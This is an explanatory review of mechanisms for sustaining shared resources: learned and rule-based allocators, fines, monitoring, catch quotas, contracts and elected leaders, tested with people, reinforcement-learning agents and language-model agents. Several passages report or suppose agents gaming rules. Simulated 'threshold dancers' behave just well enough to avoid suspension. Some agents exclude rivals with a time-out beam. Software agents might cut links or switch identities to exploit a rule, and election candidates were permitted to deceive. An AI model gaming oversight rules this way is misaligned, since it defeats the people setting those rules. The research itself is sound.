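(The preprint sets the growth factor r at 1.4 in a formula that multiplies returns by 1 + r, which would make them grow by 140%. Its text uses 40%, and the journal version corrects r to 0.4.)

A full pool of 200 units stays full if the players return 142.9 units (200/1.4), or 5/7 of what they received. Each player then gets 50 units a round, returns 35.7 and keeps 14.3, or 571 units over 40 rounds. The pool shrinks quickly if they return less. In a sample screen from Koster and colleagues' preprint, the four players return 14, 0, 0 and 28 units. Those 42 units grow to 58.8, so the pool loses 70% of its size in one round.

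This problem is easier than GovSim's lake in one respect, because players can keep only what the planner gives them and so cannot take more than their share. The players came from the UK and the US, could not talk to one another, and did not know how many rounds there would be. Their pay depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, which gave them little reason to wait until the end to act greedily.

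### Three fixed rules

Koster and colleagues first tried planners that follow a fixed formula:

offer = w × pool/4 + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return / everyone's last returns)

The weight on equality, w, is 1 under the equal rule, 0.5 under the mixed rule, and 0 under the proportional rule.

The weight determines whether returning an extra unit pays. Suppose the pool is below its maximum and a player who has been returning the average amount returns one unit more. The next pool is 1.4 units larger. Under the equal rule, the player gets a quarter of that, 0.35 units, and the other three get the rest. Under the proportional rule, the player gets all 1.4 units. In general, the player's next offer rises by

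1.4 × (1 − 0.75w)

This is more than 1 only if w is below 0.38. Under the mixed rule it is 0.875, so a player who thinks one round ahead still does slightly better by keeping the unit.

The proportional rule can permanently exclude a player. As long as the pool is below 200, each player's next offer is exactly 1.4 times what that player returned. A player who returns nothing even once is therefore offered nothing in the next round and has nothing to return, and other players' returns can't raise that offer. A player whose offers shrink slowly ends up in the same poverty trap, because players can only return whole units and have to keep any offer smaller than 1.

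Players can also fall behind without being especially selfish. When the pool is full, they compete for shares of a fixed 200 units. If one player returns all 50 units and the others return a sustainable 36 each, the first player is next offered 63 units and the others 46 each.

Forty groups of people played under each rule, and another forty under the learned planner described below:

| Planner | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four active | Gini of earnings |
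|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

Under the equal and mixed rules, a game either kept all four players or collapsed for everyone. Most games collapsed, which is why the Gini coefficients for these rules are so low. The proportional rule kept more pools alive by losing players. In one simulated game, three of the four dropped out early and the last one maintained the pool alone. The pool was by then hardly a shared resource, and a sole user has no reason to overuse it.

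### A planner trained on imitation players

Koster and colleagues had a neural network learn how to divide the pool instead of choosing w by hand. Training it on live players would have taken too many games, so they collected 537 games that people had played under various planners and trained other networks to imitate the players. Each imitation player uses the current offers, everyone's last returns and the size of the pool to predict how much a person would return. The planner network then played repeatedly with these imitations and adjusted its offers. Its goal, which did not include equality, was to raise the total amount that the four players kept over 40 rounds.

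When 40 new groups of people played with the trained planner, they earned more than under any fixed rule. Their reported earnings were about 150% above those under the proportional rule, which literally means two and a half times as much but may be intended to mean one and a half times. Earnings were also more equal than under the proportional rule. However, the planner did not keep the pool going measurably longer. It did so in 65% of games, against 60% without it, a difference of two games in forty.

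Koster and colleagues are less clear about how many players the planner kept. They write that 65% of the planner's games lasted with at least one player, "and 55% of these were with all four players", and the preprint has the same wording. Read literally, this means that all four players stayed in 55% of 65%, or about 36%, of the planner's games, which is barely more than the mixed rule's 30%.

But the sentence may mean that 55% of all the planner's games ended with everyone active, since 55% of 40 games is exactly 22. The literal reading doesn't fit the number of games. If 26 of the 40 games lasted, 14 of them would round to 54% and 15 to 58%.

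The choice of reading changes how strong the evidence is. By Fisher's exact test, if the planner were no better than the mixed rule, a gap at least as large as 14 games against 12 would occur about 81% of the time, compared with about 4% for 22 against 12. The average number of active players over a whole game was higher under the planner than under the equal and proportional rules, but not clearly higher than under the mixed rule. The data are public, so a recount could show which reading is correct. Until then, there is good evidence that the planner raises earnings but only weak evidence that it includes more people than the mixed rule.

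Forty rounds is also a short time. In 512 simulated games of up to 1,000 rounds, Koster and colleagues found that the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The planner delayed collapse considerably, but most of its pools still ran out well before the end. These figures are reliable only if the imitation players kept behaving like people for far longer than any person had played.

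### Short exclusions and a generous return

The learned planner divided the pool unequally when it was low and more equally as it filled up. To check that the size of the pool caused this, Koster and colleagues gave the planner false readings of its size in simulation. When the reading was 90% too low, the planner's offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. When the reading was too high, the offers became more equal.

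The planner also treated free riders differently from the fixed rules. The equal rule gives them a full share until the pool is empty, and the proportional rule shuts them out for good. The planner typically offered them nothing for one to five rounds, then made a fairly large offer that let them take part again. This is much closer to Ostrom's principle that penalties should start small than to a grim trigger.

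Koster and colleagues suggest that the planner encouraged players to return more. Under the proportional rule, an offer depends on what the player returned in the previous round. Under the planner, offers were most strongly linked to what the player returned in the same round, so the planner's generosity seemed to come before the player's. Part of this link may arise simply because players can't return more than they have just received.

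In the games that lasted under the planner, groups that earned more were also more equal (a correlation of −0.5 between earnings and the Gini coefficient), so the planner's higher earnings there did not depend on greater inequality. Under the proportional rule, groups that earned more were less equal (a correlation of 0.69).

Even so, individual players might well think the planner unfair. The preprint's supplementary results show that it sometimes excluded people who had returned a sizeable amount in the previous round, and the decisions of a neural network come without an explanation.

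### The same idea in one line

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner's main habit. It uses the same formula as the fixed rules, but the weight on equality now depends on the pool:

w = (pool / 200)²²

With such a high exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows the offers when one player returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts.

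| Pool | Weight on equality, w | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 50.0 |

When the pool is below about 169 units, the player who returned nothing gets less than 1 unit and is out of the game for that round.

Koster and colleagues chose the exponent by trying many values on imitation players and picking the one that produced the highest earnings. They explain that the pool has to be large before the rule readmits anyone, because otherwise the returning players get too little to take part properly. A high exponent also strengthens the incentive to return units. A player who returns an extra unit gets at least that much back in the next round only while w is below 0.38. With an exponent of 22, that holds for any pool below about 191 units,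 but with an exponent of 1 it would hold only below 76, and players would have a short-term reason to free ride most of the time.

An allocator can readmit a free rider as the pool recovers. Suppose all four players start with 50 units, and one keeps everything while the others return four fifths. The pool falls to 168, and the allocator next offers the free rider only 0.9 units. The other three continue as before, the pool recovers to 187, and the free rider gets 10.8 units. If the free rider then returns four fifths too, the pool fills up and everyone receives 50 again.

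But the rule doesn't deter a determined free rider. If one player never returns anything and the other three keep returning four fifths, the pool rises and falls between about 178 and 198. The free rider gets a large offer whenever the pool is nearly full and averages about 20 units a round, while the others keep about 11 each.

They can stop this by returning a little less. If the three return 5/7 of their offers instead of 4/5, the pool settles at about 150 and the free rider gets almost nothing. Each of the three still receives 50 units and keeps 14.3, the same as with four active players and a full pool. They could even keep about 15.5 each by holding the pool at 165, just low enough to leave the fourth player out. The rule therefore readmits players only when the others return more than their own interest requires.

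### How people responded

People did better than this calculation might suggest. In Experiment 2, Koster and colleagues compared the simple rule with the proportional rule and the learned planner, using 40 groups each, and this time told the players in advance about the planner they would face. The simple rule and the learned planner both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule and kept more players active on average. Earnings did not clearly differ between the simple rule and the learned planner, but the simple rule had the lowest Gini coefficient of the three.

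For Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues trained new imitation players on 990 games, including games under the better planners, and then used those players to train a new planner. With 80 groups each, groups earned more under the new planner than under the simple rule, but the simple rule was again more equal. Some of this trade-off seems hard to avoid. When they added a penalty for inequality to the planner's goal in simulation, both the Gini coefficient and earnings fell as the penalty rose.

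Experiment 4 tested whether the results would hold once players had experience with the game. Eighty groups each played three games in a row, half with the new planner and half with the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The proportional groups were also told explicitly that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer, and that any one player could gain by keeping more.

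Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though the players had known the sustainable amount from the start. Knowing that amount was evidently not enough for these human players, though it was for GPT-4o-mini's agents on the lake. Koster and colleagues did not include the simple rule in this experiment, so it is unclear whether groups would also get better at using it or at exploiting it.

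In questionnaires after Experiments 2 and 3, players clearly preferred the simple rule to the learned planner, although the newer planner had earned them more. They rated the rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again.

The lower inequality may explain some of this, but so may the instructions. Players under the simple rule read that the manager would give to everyone when there was plenty and favour those who returned the most when there was little. Players under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of how well people understood them. Giving both groups the same vague description would separate the two. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because a neural network usually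 can't be explained to people the way a two-sentence rule can.

When Koster and colleagues simulated severe scarcity by shrinking the pool or slowing its growth, results got worse by about the same amount under every planner. No experiment added a selfish newcomer. All the players in the experiments were people, so the results provide little evidence about how language models would respond to being shut out and let back in.

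### Many overlapping pools

Real users often share several resources with different neighbours. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* extends the problem to a network of 50 simulated individuals with an average of four neighbours each. Each individual has a local pool that it shares with its neighbours, so someone with four neighbours belongs to five pools.

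In each round, an individual either contributes or doesn't. A contributor with d neighbours puts in d + 1 units plus half of any units it holds above that, split equally among its pools. With four neighbours and 20 units, for example, it contributes 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 units, or 2.5 to each pool. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a maximum, and a planner divides it among its members. The maximum falls steeply when members stop contributing. A pool of five can hold 250 units if all of them contribute, but only 90 if three do.

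Everyone also loses d units to upkeep, plus 5% of any holdings above d. Each individual then compares its net gain with a random neighbour's. The better the neighbour did, the more likely the individual is to copy its behaviour.

The poverty trap is harsher here than in the game with people. An individual with fewer than d + 1 units can't contribute at all. Under the proportional rule, someone who stops contributing gets no income, and upkeep reduces their savings. Once they fall below that minimum, they can never contribute again, even if they would now copy a neighbour who contributes.

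Both fixed rules failed. Equal shares drove contributions and holdings to nearly zero. In three of the four kinds of network, everyone ended up equally poor, so the Gini was close to 0. In the fourth, where connections are random, the Gini was close to 1 because a few individuals held the little that was left. Proportional shares kept about half of the population contributing, with a Gini of about 0.65.

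A learned planner trained to raise average holdings did much better. Over 200 rounds, nearly everyone contributed, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. This result comes from scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many neighbours and most individuals have few.

Splitting each pool equally can't bring the Gini of such a network much below 0.3. If everyone contributes and every full pool is split equally, each member gets 50 units from each of its pools. Someone with two neighbours belongs to three pools and receives 150 units a round, while a hub with 19 neighbours belongs to twenty and receives 1,000. In simulations with forced contributions and equal splits, the Gini was 0.28. The network can therefore be quite unequal even when each pool is fair to its members. To reduce this inequality further, a planner would have to give hubs less than an equal share of each pool.

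The planner learned its policy partly by imitating "teachers", hand-written rules that included a version of Koster and colleagues' pool-dependent rule with an exponent of 13. With that rule among the teachers, 7 of 8 training runs got more than 90% of the population to contribute. Without teachers, or with only the equal and proportional rules to imitate, none of the 8 did. The network result therefore partly extends the earlier rule and does not independently confirm it.

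#### Who needs protection

As with the four-player game, the researchers looked for simple rules that reproduce the planner's behaviour. Both of their rules divide part of a pool equally and part in proportion to contributions, and give the rest to the individual at the pool's centre regardless of contribution.

One of them, called M1, sets these weights according to the average holdings of the pool's members. In the poorest pools, it shares about 40% equally and 55% in proportion to contributions. In all richer pools, it shares at least 87% in proportion to contributions.

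This is nearly the opposite of what Koster and colleagues found, since their planner allocated least equally when the pool was low. The difference probably comes from the games. An excluded player in the four-player game can start returning units as soon as an offer arrives, so a few rounds without one do no lasting harm. In the network, anyone who falls below the minimum can't contribute, so it makes sense to support poor members before that happens. The planner also responds to the size of the pool, while the network's rule responds to members' savings. M1 reproduces the planner least accurately in the poorest pools, so the 40% is only approximate. It would be risky to take "be strict when resources are scarce" as a general lesson, because strictness could permanently remove agents who need a minimum to take part.

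The other rule, M2, also takes into account how many neighbours the centre of the pool has:

| Neighbours of the individual at the centre | What M2 does with the pool |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mostly proportional, but the centre gets up to 47% outright at middling levels of wealth |
| 3 | Almost entirely proportional |
| 4 to 6 | Almost entirely proportional, with about 6% shared equally in the poorest pools |
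| 7 to 19 | Mostly proportional, with up to 32% shared equally when members are rich |

The aim is to keep individuals at the edge of the network from running out of the resource, and to redistribute some of what collects around the hubs.

The researchers then tested all the planners on new networks for 20,000 rounds, a hundred times as long as a training episode. Under the neural planner, contributions fell and inequality rose on two kinds of network. M1 worked well only when everyone had the same number of neighbours. M2 kept contributions high on all four kinds, and its Gini coefficients of 0.28, 0.21 and 0.05 on the three uneven kinds were almost identical to those under full contribution and equal shares. It is a little surprising that M2 worked for longer than the neural planner it approximates. Perhaps averaging the neural planner's decisions removed some behaviour that suited only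 the networks it had trained on.

M2 also remained stable when the researchers changed the growth rate, the pools' capacity, the network's size and how randomly individuals copied each other. In these tests, they rescaled everyone's holdings by the theoretical ideal for the new conditions, so anyone using the rule would need to know that ideal.

M2 is also much harder to explain than a single line, because it has three weights for each of 46 combinations of connections and wealth. It would therefore lose some of the clarity that people seemed to like in Koster and colleagues' rule. Its subjects can't react to it, because they copy successful neighbours without understanding the rule and their connections never change. Software agents, however, might notice that individuals with only two neighbours can get nearly half of their own pool for free, and cut their other connections to qualify.

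## Do quotas, fines and monitoring stop overuse?

When no planner assigns shares, a fisher on GovSim's lake gains a net 0.6 tons by catching one ton more than the group agreed. A quota of 10 tons each removes that gain only if someone enforces it.

### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a monitor notices a fisher's extra ton with probability q, and the fisher then pays a fine F. On average the extra ton costs the fisher q × F, so it stops paying when

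q × F > private gain

If a fisher gains 0.6 tons by overfishing and has a 25% chance of being detected, the fine must exceed 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 tons to deter it. At a 10% chance, the fine must exceed 6 tons, and if detection is certain, it need only exceed 0.6 tons. GovSim shows every fisher's catch to the others after each month, so its agents already have perfect monitoring but no way to collect a fine.

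The gain from an extra ton can be as high as a full ton, as in the last month of a run with a known end. At 25% detection, only a fine above 4 tons would outweigh that gain. The fine also has to grow with the offence. If it is a flat 2.5 tons, taking one extra ton leaves the fisher worse off on average, but taking ten brings a gain of 6 tons against an average fine of only 0.625 tons.

Large fines can reduce the need for monitoring only if agents can pay them. A 12-ton fine deters overuse with a detection rate just over 5%, but in Rehm's game, where each agent needs 7 tons a round, an agent that lands 11 tons and has no savings can pay at most 4 without starving. A 4-ton fine deters only if the chance of detection is above 15%, and a larger one removes such an agent from the game.

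Monitors also make mistakes. If a monitor wrongly accuses 5% of honest fishers, taking an extra ton raises the chance of a fine from 5% to 25%, an increase of 20 percentage points. The condition becomes 0.20 × F > 0.6, so the fine F must exceed 3 tons. At that level, honest fishers each lose about 0.15 tons a month on average to wrongful fines.

### Who pays for the monitor

When one fisher takes an extra ton, the other four lose 0.4 tons each, or 1.6 in total. Giving up 1 ton for an inspection that prevents this is worthwhile for the four together but not for any one of them alone. Each would rather someone else did it, so enforcement has the same free-rider problem as the fishery.

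Angry people sometimes punish others despite the personal drawbacks. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that people who feel cheated don't stop to weigh these drawbacks and would find it painful to hold back. It is unclear whether software agents have anything equivalent.

A group can also reward its monitors. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes an irrigation model she built with Franz Weissing. Farmers in the model limit water theft only if monitors gain enough from finding a thief to justify the effort of looking.

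Letting monitors keep the fines gives them a reason to check, but it can't eliminate cheating. Suppose the monitor gives up 0.5 tons to make a check and the fine is 2.4 tons. The monitor gains from checking only while more than 21% (0.5/2.4) of the fishers are cheating. If fewer cheat, the monitor stops checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. A fixed wage avoids this, but then somebody has to make sure the monitor does the work.

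The wage for monitoring needn't be large. If each of five fishers has a 25% chance of being checked each month, there are 1.25 checks a month on average, which take about 0.6 tons of fish in wages. If all five would otherwise land an extra ton each month and later have to let the lake refill, monitoring saves them 5 tons.

### Fines and promises in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by letting some groups of people make agreements, some punish one another, and some do both.

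In the basic experiment, eight people each got 10 or 25 tokens per round and divided them between a shared resource and an alternative with a fixed return. The more tokens the group put into the resource, the less each token earned there. The resource reset every round and couldn't collapse, so the experiments measure how much groups wasted, not whether the resource would survive.

A group earned the most by putting in 36 tokens altogether, whereas purely selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64. If X is the group's total, these figures imply that it gets the following share of the best possible gain:

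net yield = X × (72 − X) / 36²

With 64 tokens, the net yield is just over 39%. Real groups with 25 tokens each and no way to talk averaged only 21%, which corresponds to about 68 tokens.

Ostrom's 2002 chapter gives the results for the other conditions, which she credits to her 1994 book with Gardner and Walker. These results are all for players with 25 tokens.

| Condition | Net yield | After subtracting fees and fines |
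|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% |
| A conversation before every round | 73% | 73% |
| One conversation, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| A conversation, then fines that the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone left people worse off than no governance. Players could pay a fee to fine another player, whom they knew only by a computer number. They mostly fined heavy users of the resource, but they issued so many fines that the cost exceeded the benefit.

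Repeated discussion helped more than fines imposed by the experimenters. In groups that talked only once, these fines raised the net yield from 55% to 67%, but groups that talked before every round reached 73% without any fines. Only groups that voted for fines did better, and their members broke agreements 4% of the time. This last result may overstate the benefit of fines, because groups that vote for them could be more cooperative to begin with.

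Learning the best joint strategy does not explain most of the benefit of talking. Ostrom cites an experiment by Robert Moir in which players heard exactly which joint strategy would earn the group the most, but this changed their behaviour for only one round. Players who could talk also made promises and scolded whoever had broken them, without knowing who it was.

The results still depended on how strong the temptation was. When players had only 10 tokens each, and could do less damage, repeated conversation raised the net yield from 34% to 99%. Ostrom compares these players to farmers cutting trees with handsaws, and players with 25 tokens to farmers with chainsaws. Software agents that can send thousands of requests a second are more like the players with 25 tokens.

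Later evidence is less favourable to fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not players could talk. Communication worked, and it made punishment unnecessary. They note that peer punishment had succeeded earlier in games with linear costs and benefits, unlike theirs. The laboratory evidence is therefore fairly strong for letting people talk but mixed for adding fines.

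### Catch quotas in real fisheries

An individual catch quota entitles its holder to a fixed share of a season's total catch, and the holder can often lease or sell it. Holders have a reason to want a healthy fish stock because it makes their quota worth more. But a fisher with a fifth of the quota bears only a fifth of the future loss from a ton they catch illegally, so quotas also need monitoring and fines.

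The best-known evidence that quotas work is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* by Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham (2008). They used catch records from 1950 to 2003 to compare 121 fisheries that had individual quotas with more than 11,000 others. By 2003, the fisheries with quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others.

There are two main reasons for caution. First, governments didn't assign quotas at random, so the fisheries that got them may have been better managed anyway, although Costello and colleagues tried to adjust for some of the differences. Second, they counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its earlier maximum, but a low catch may mean either that few fish are left or that a strict limit is protecting them.

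Michael Melnychuk, Timothy Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, compared management methods using scientific assessments of 345 fish stocks. Fishers overexploited 9% of the stocks under individual quotas, 13% of those with only a cap on the whole fleet's catch, and 41% of those where managers limited fishing effort, for example by restricting days at sea. Neither kind of quota had a detectable effect on the number of fish.

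The difference between 41% and 13% suggests that most of the benefit comes from capping the total. Dividing the cap among individuals seems to add much less, at least for the fish.

Individual quotas can make a large difference to the people who work in a fishery. After they began in the Bering Sea crab fisheries in 2005, the number of boats fishing for Bristol Bay red king crab fell by about two thirds in one season. Owners who left could sell or lease their quota. Deckhands also lost jobs, but most had no quota to sell.

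### Agents that shut one another out

Learning agents can also preserve a resource by excluding one another, even without being told to. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents to collect apples on a map. Each agent learned by trial and error and was rewarded only for the apples it collected.

The apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of producing a new apple if more than four apples are nearby, and a 1% chance if only one or two are. If agents pick every apple in an area, nothing grows there again until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing earns no reward and takes time away from collecting apples.

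For about the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they learned to harvest efficiently and stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about game 1,500, they learned to remove competitors with the beam, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its pre-collapse level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

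Hitting other agents differs from fining them because agents could hit anyone, including those who had taken very little. It worked by reducing the number of agents harvesting at one time. The agents had not learned restraint, and they spent part of each game unable to play.

When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it guarded a small territory, in effect making it private, and harvested it sustainably. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map.

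Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam and varied the walls. Inequality was higher on maps where each region had a single entrance, because one agent could keep the others out. The first agent to learn to do this took most of the apples for a long time. Where the regions were equally rich, others eventually caught up, but on a map with one richer region they never did.

The agents also fought more than was good for the group. After training, an agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group earned the most in total when seven players did not use it.

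### Contracts that pay the victims

A contract can remove the gain from overuse without excluding any agents. In *Get It in Writing*, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) let reinforcement-learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward. For example, an agent might promise to give the others some of its reward whenever it takes too much. The contract applies only if the agents accept it voluntarily.

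On the lake, the contract could require a fisher to give each of the other four 0.4 tons for every extra ton caught. The fisher's gain of 0.6 tons then becomes a loss of 1 ton, equal to the group's net loss from the extra ton. The transfer compensates the fishers who lost, so nothing is wasted.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that such contracts maximize total welfare if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts. The proof applies to agents that cannot gain by departing from their plans at any point in the game. They also tested contracts with learning agents in several games, including one with a common pool.

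The largest total catch may not be shared fairly. Suppose the fishers know they will empty the lake and get 32 tons each without a contract, but can land 600 tons in total over the year with one. If one fisher can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can propose 33 tons for each of the other four and 468 for itself. Everyone gains by accepting, but the Gini coefficient is 0.58. Like fines, contracts require the agents to see each catch and have some way to penalize violators.

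### Language models that can punish

Most experiments on punishment among language models use public-goods games, in which agents contribute to a pool instead of taking from it, and each round starts afresh. These games have no stock that can collapse, so they measure cooperation but not survival.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed rewards and punishments, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, an agent could spend a token to give another agent 1 token or to take away 3.

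A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed. The last column below shows the earnings lost to punishment, calculated from these figures.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Earned per round | Implied loss from punishment |
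|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

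Llama-3.3-70B's agents contributed the most, about as much as people in a similar experiment, but GPT-4o's agents earned more because they rarely punished anyone. o3-mini's agents, on high reasoning, would have been better off contributing nothing and leaving one another alone, although this result and o1-preview's each come from a single run.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the models trained to reason at length contributed less than the others. They also found that every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the reverse. All these models are now old, but a more lasting problem is that every group could choose to use sanctions, so the experiment can't show whether having that option caused the cooperation. The main results also don't report inequality.

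*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares groups with and without punishment. Four agents play ten rounds, and each agent receives 20 points per round. An agent gains 0.6 points for each point it keeps instead of contributing, the same gain as on the lake. Each point an agent spends on punishment takes 3 points from the target.

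In human experiments, the option to punish usually raises contributions. Bin Tareaf could make the comparison for nine open models, and in four of them the option significantly lowered final contributions, by as much as 53% of an agent's points. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

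The agents' punishments were large enough to deter free riding. At the median, each agent spent 2.5 points per round, so a group of four removed 30 points, while a complete free rider gains only 12. Spending on punishment was still linked to falling contributions, perhaps because the agents punished the wrong targets or because those they punished retaliated by contributing less. The agents may also have punished more because contributions were already falling.

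The contrast with people may be partly due to how much the models contributed before punishment was introduced. Without punishment, human contributions typically fall to about 15% by the last round, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Several of Bin Tareaf's models already contributed nearly everything, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions. The result is a good reason not to assume that fines work on language models as they do on people, but it doesn't show that fines fail when agents are overusing a resource.

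Dante's dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, offers some evidence from a game more like the lake scenario. It rebuilds the 1992 common-pool experiment with language-model agents and reports the same central results. But the models' training data may have included accounts of that experiment, so the agents could repeat its outcome without responding to the fines.

Bin Tareaf's other tests show why this is a serious concern. In one, an agent could accept an offer or reject it and receive 40 points instead. Only one of twelve models set its acceptance threshold where the payoffs required. A similar test of Dante's agents would change the fines enough that the best strategy differed from the one in the published experiment.

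#### Reputation

A reputation system lets agents avoid known cheats without fines. In *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, Siyue Ren and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents form opinions of one another through direct dealings and gossip, then choose whom to deal with. Cooperation lasted longer, and the agents stopped dealing with those that exploited others.

Reputation is harder to apply to a common-pool resource than to trade, because a fisher with a bad reputation can keep fishing without willing partners. It protects the lake only if the others can respond by restricting the fisher's catch, for example with a smaller quota or a ban. An agent with several identities can also abandon one that has a bad reputation, unless the group knows which identities belong to the same agent.

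### Taxes, audits and suspensions

A company that runs a platform for agents can add oversight software that taxes their transactions, audits some of them or suspends agents that behave badly. Aiersilan and Savitt tested several such measures in a simulated market with no common pool, varying each one separately within their strict scenario. "Harm" here is the average probability that an accepted deal was harmful.

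| Change | Harm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax from 0 to 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136 → 72 |
| Share of deals audited from 0 to 50% | 0.299 → 0.300 | 112 → 107 |
| Suspension threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147 → 109 |
| Suspension threshold from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 → 0.335 | 109 → 38 |

With a lower threshold, the software suspends agents sooner. Moderate suspension reduced harm but also lowered welfare considerably. Very strict suspension increased harm and lowered welfare even further, possibly because it also removed agents whose deals were mostly good.

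Taxes and audits did not reduce harm because these scripted agents could not respond to a fine of any size. Suspension can work on such agents because it removes them, regardless of how they respond. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well taxes and audits would work on agents that adapt.

Agents that do respond to a rule may game it. One scenario with "threshold dancers", which behave just well enough to avoid suspension, had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios (355) but also the highest harm (0.353). A fixed quota on a shared resource can create a milder version of this problem. If every fisher takes the permitted 10 tons after the stock has fallen to 80, they overfish without breaking a rule.

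The trade-off between safety and welfare is also partly a result of how welfare is calculated. Aiersilan and Savitt's formula subtracts taxes from the agents' payoffs without crediting them to anyone. It subtracts harm to outsiders only when the rules charge the agents for it. Some of the fall in welfare under the harm charge is therefore damage that also occurred without governance but wasn't counted.

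A companion simulation combined the full harm charge with an adaptive standard for accepting deals. Harm was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed standard. This suggests that the large losses under governance in the main experiments came partly from agents and rules that couldn't adjust. In a self-published series of simulations on Manifund, a funding site, one modeller claims that regulation after deployment always fails, but unreviewed results from a single design are weak support for so general a claim.

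On the lake, a tax need not reduce welfare if the group returns the proceeds to the fishers. Suppose the group taxes only the catch above each fisher's quota and divides the proceeds equally among all five. An offender gets a fifth of the tax back, so with certain detection the rate must exceed 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 tons per extra ton to deter overfishing. If that is enough to keep everyone within the quota, nobody pays the tax, and the only cost is checking the catches.

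## Does putting one agent in charge help?

Fines and quotas need someone to count the catches and act on them, and a group may give that job to one agent. Being in charge can mean very different things, however. A leader who can only propose announces a plan, and the others still choose their own catches. A ruler who can take has a right to the resource that the others lack. In simulations with language models, leaders who propose have often helped, depending on their values, while rulers who can take have usually made things worse. (An agent that makes binding laws for everyone, like the single legislator in one of Rehm's set-ups, is a third case.)

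### A leader who can only propose

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim and called the result AgentElect. In the standard version, eight agents share a lake for six rounds. Four of them are candidates and four are voters. Each round has four steps:

1. Every candidate publishes a harvest policy.
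2. The voters each choose one, and the policy with the most votes wins.
3. All eight agents, including the winner, privately choose their own catches.
4. The winner sees what everyone took and how much is left, writes a report, and opens the discussion.

Agents don't have to follow the winning policy, and the winner can't fine anyone or limit catches. After the agents fish, the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. If the agents take 50 tons from a full lake of 100, it refills only when the factor is at least 2, which happens half the time. A good policy therefore has to leave a margin for low growth or change with the stock.

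The candidates are instructed to care about others to different degrees. An altruistic candidate puts the group's gains above its own, a prosocial one values both, an individualistic one cares only about itself, and a competitive one also wants the others to do badly. The voters have no such instructions. Faulkner and colleagues compared groups with elected leaders, groups with a permanent leader of each type, and groups with no leader. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first telling the agents to be honest and then allowing them to deceive. They also tested groups of 20 with GPT-4.1. There were 640 runs in total.

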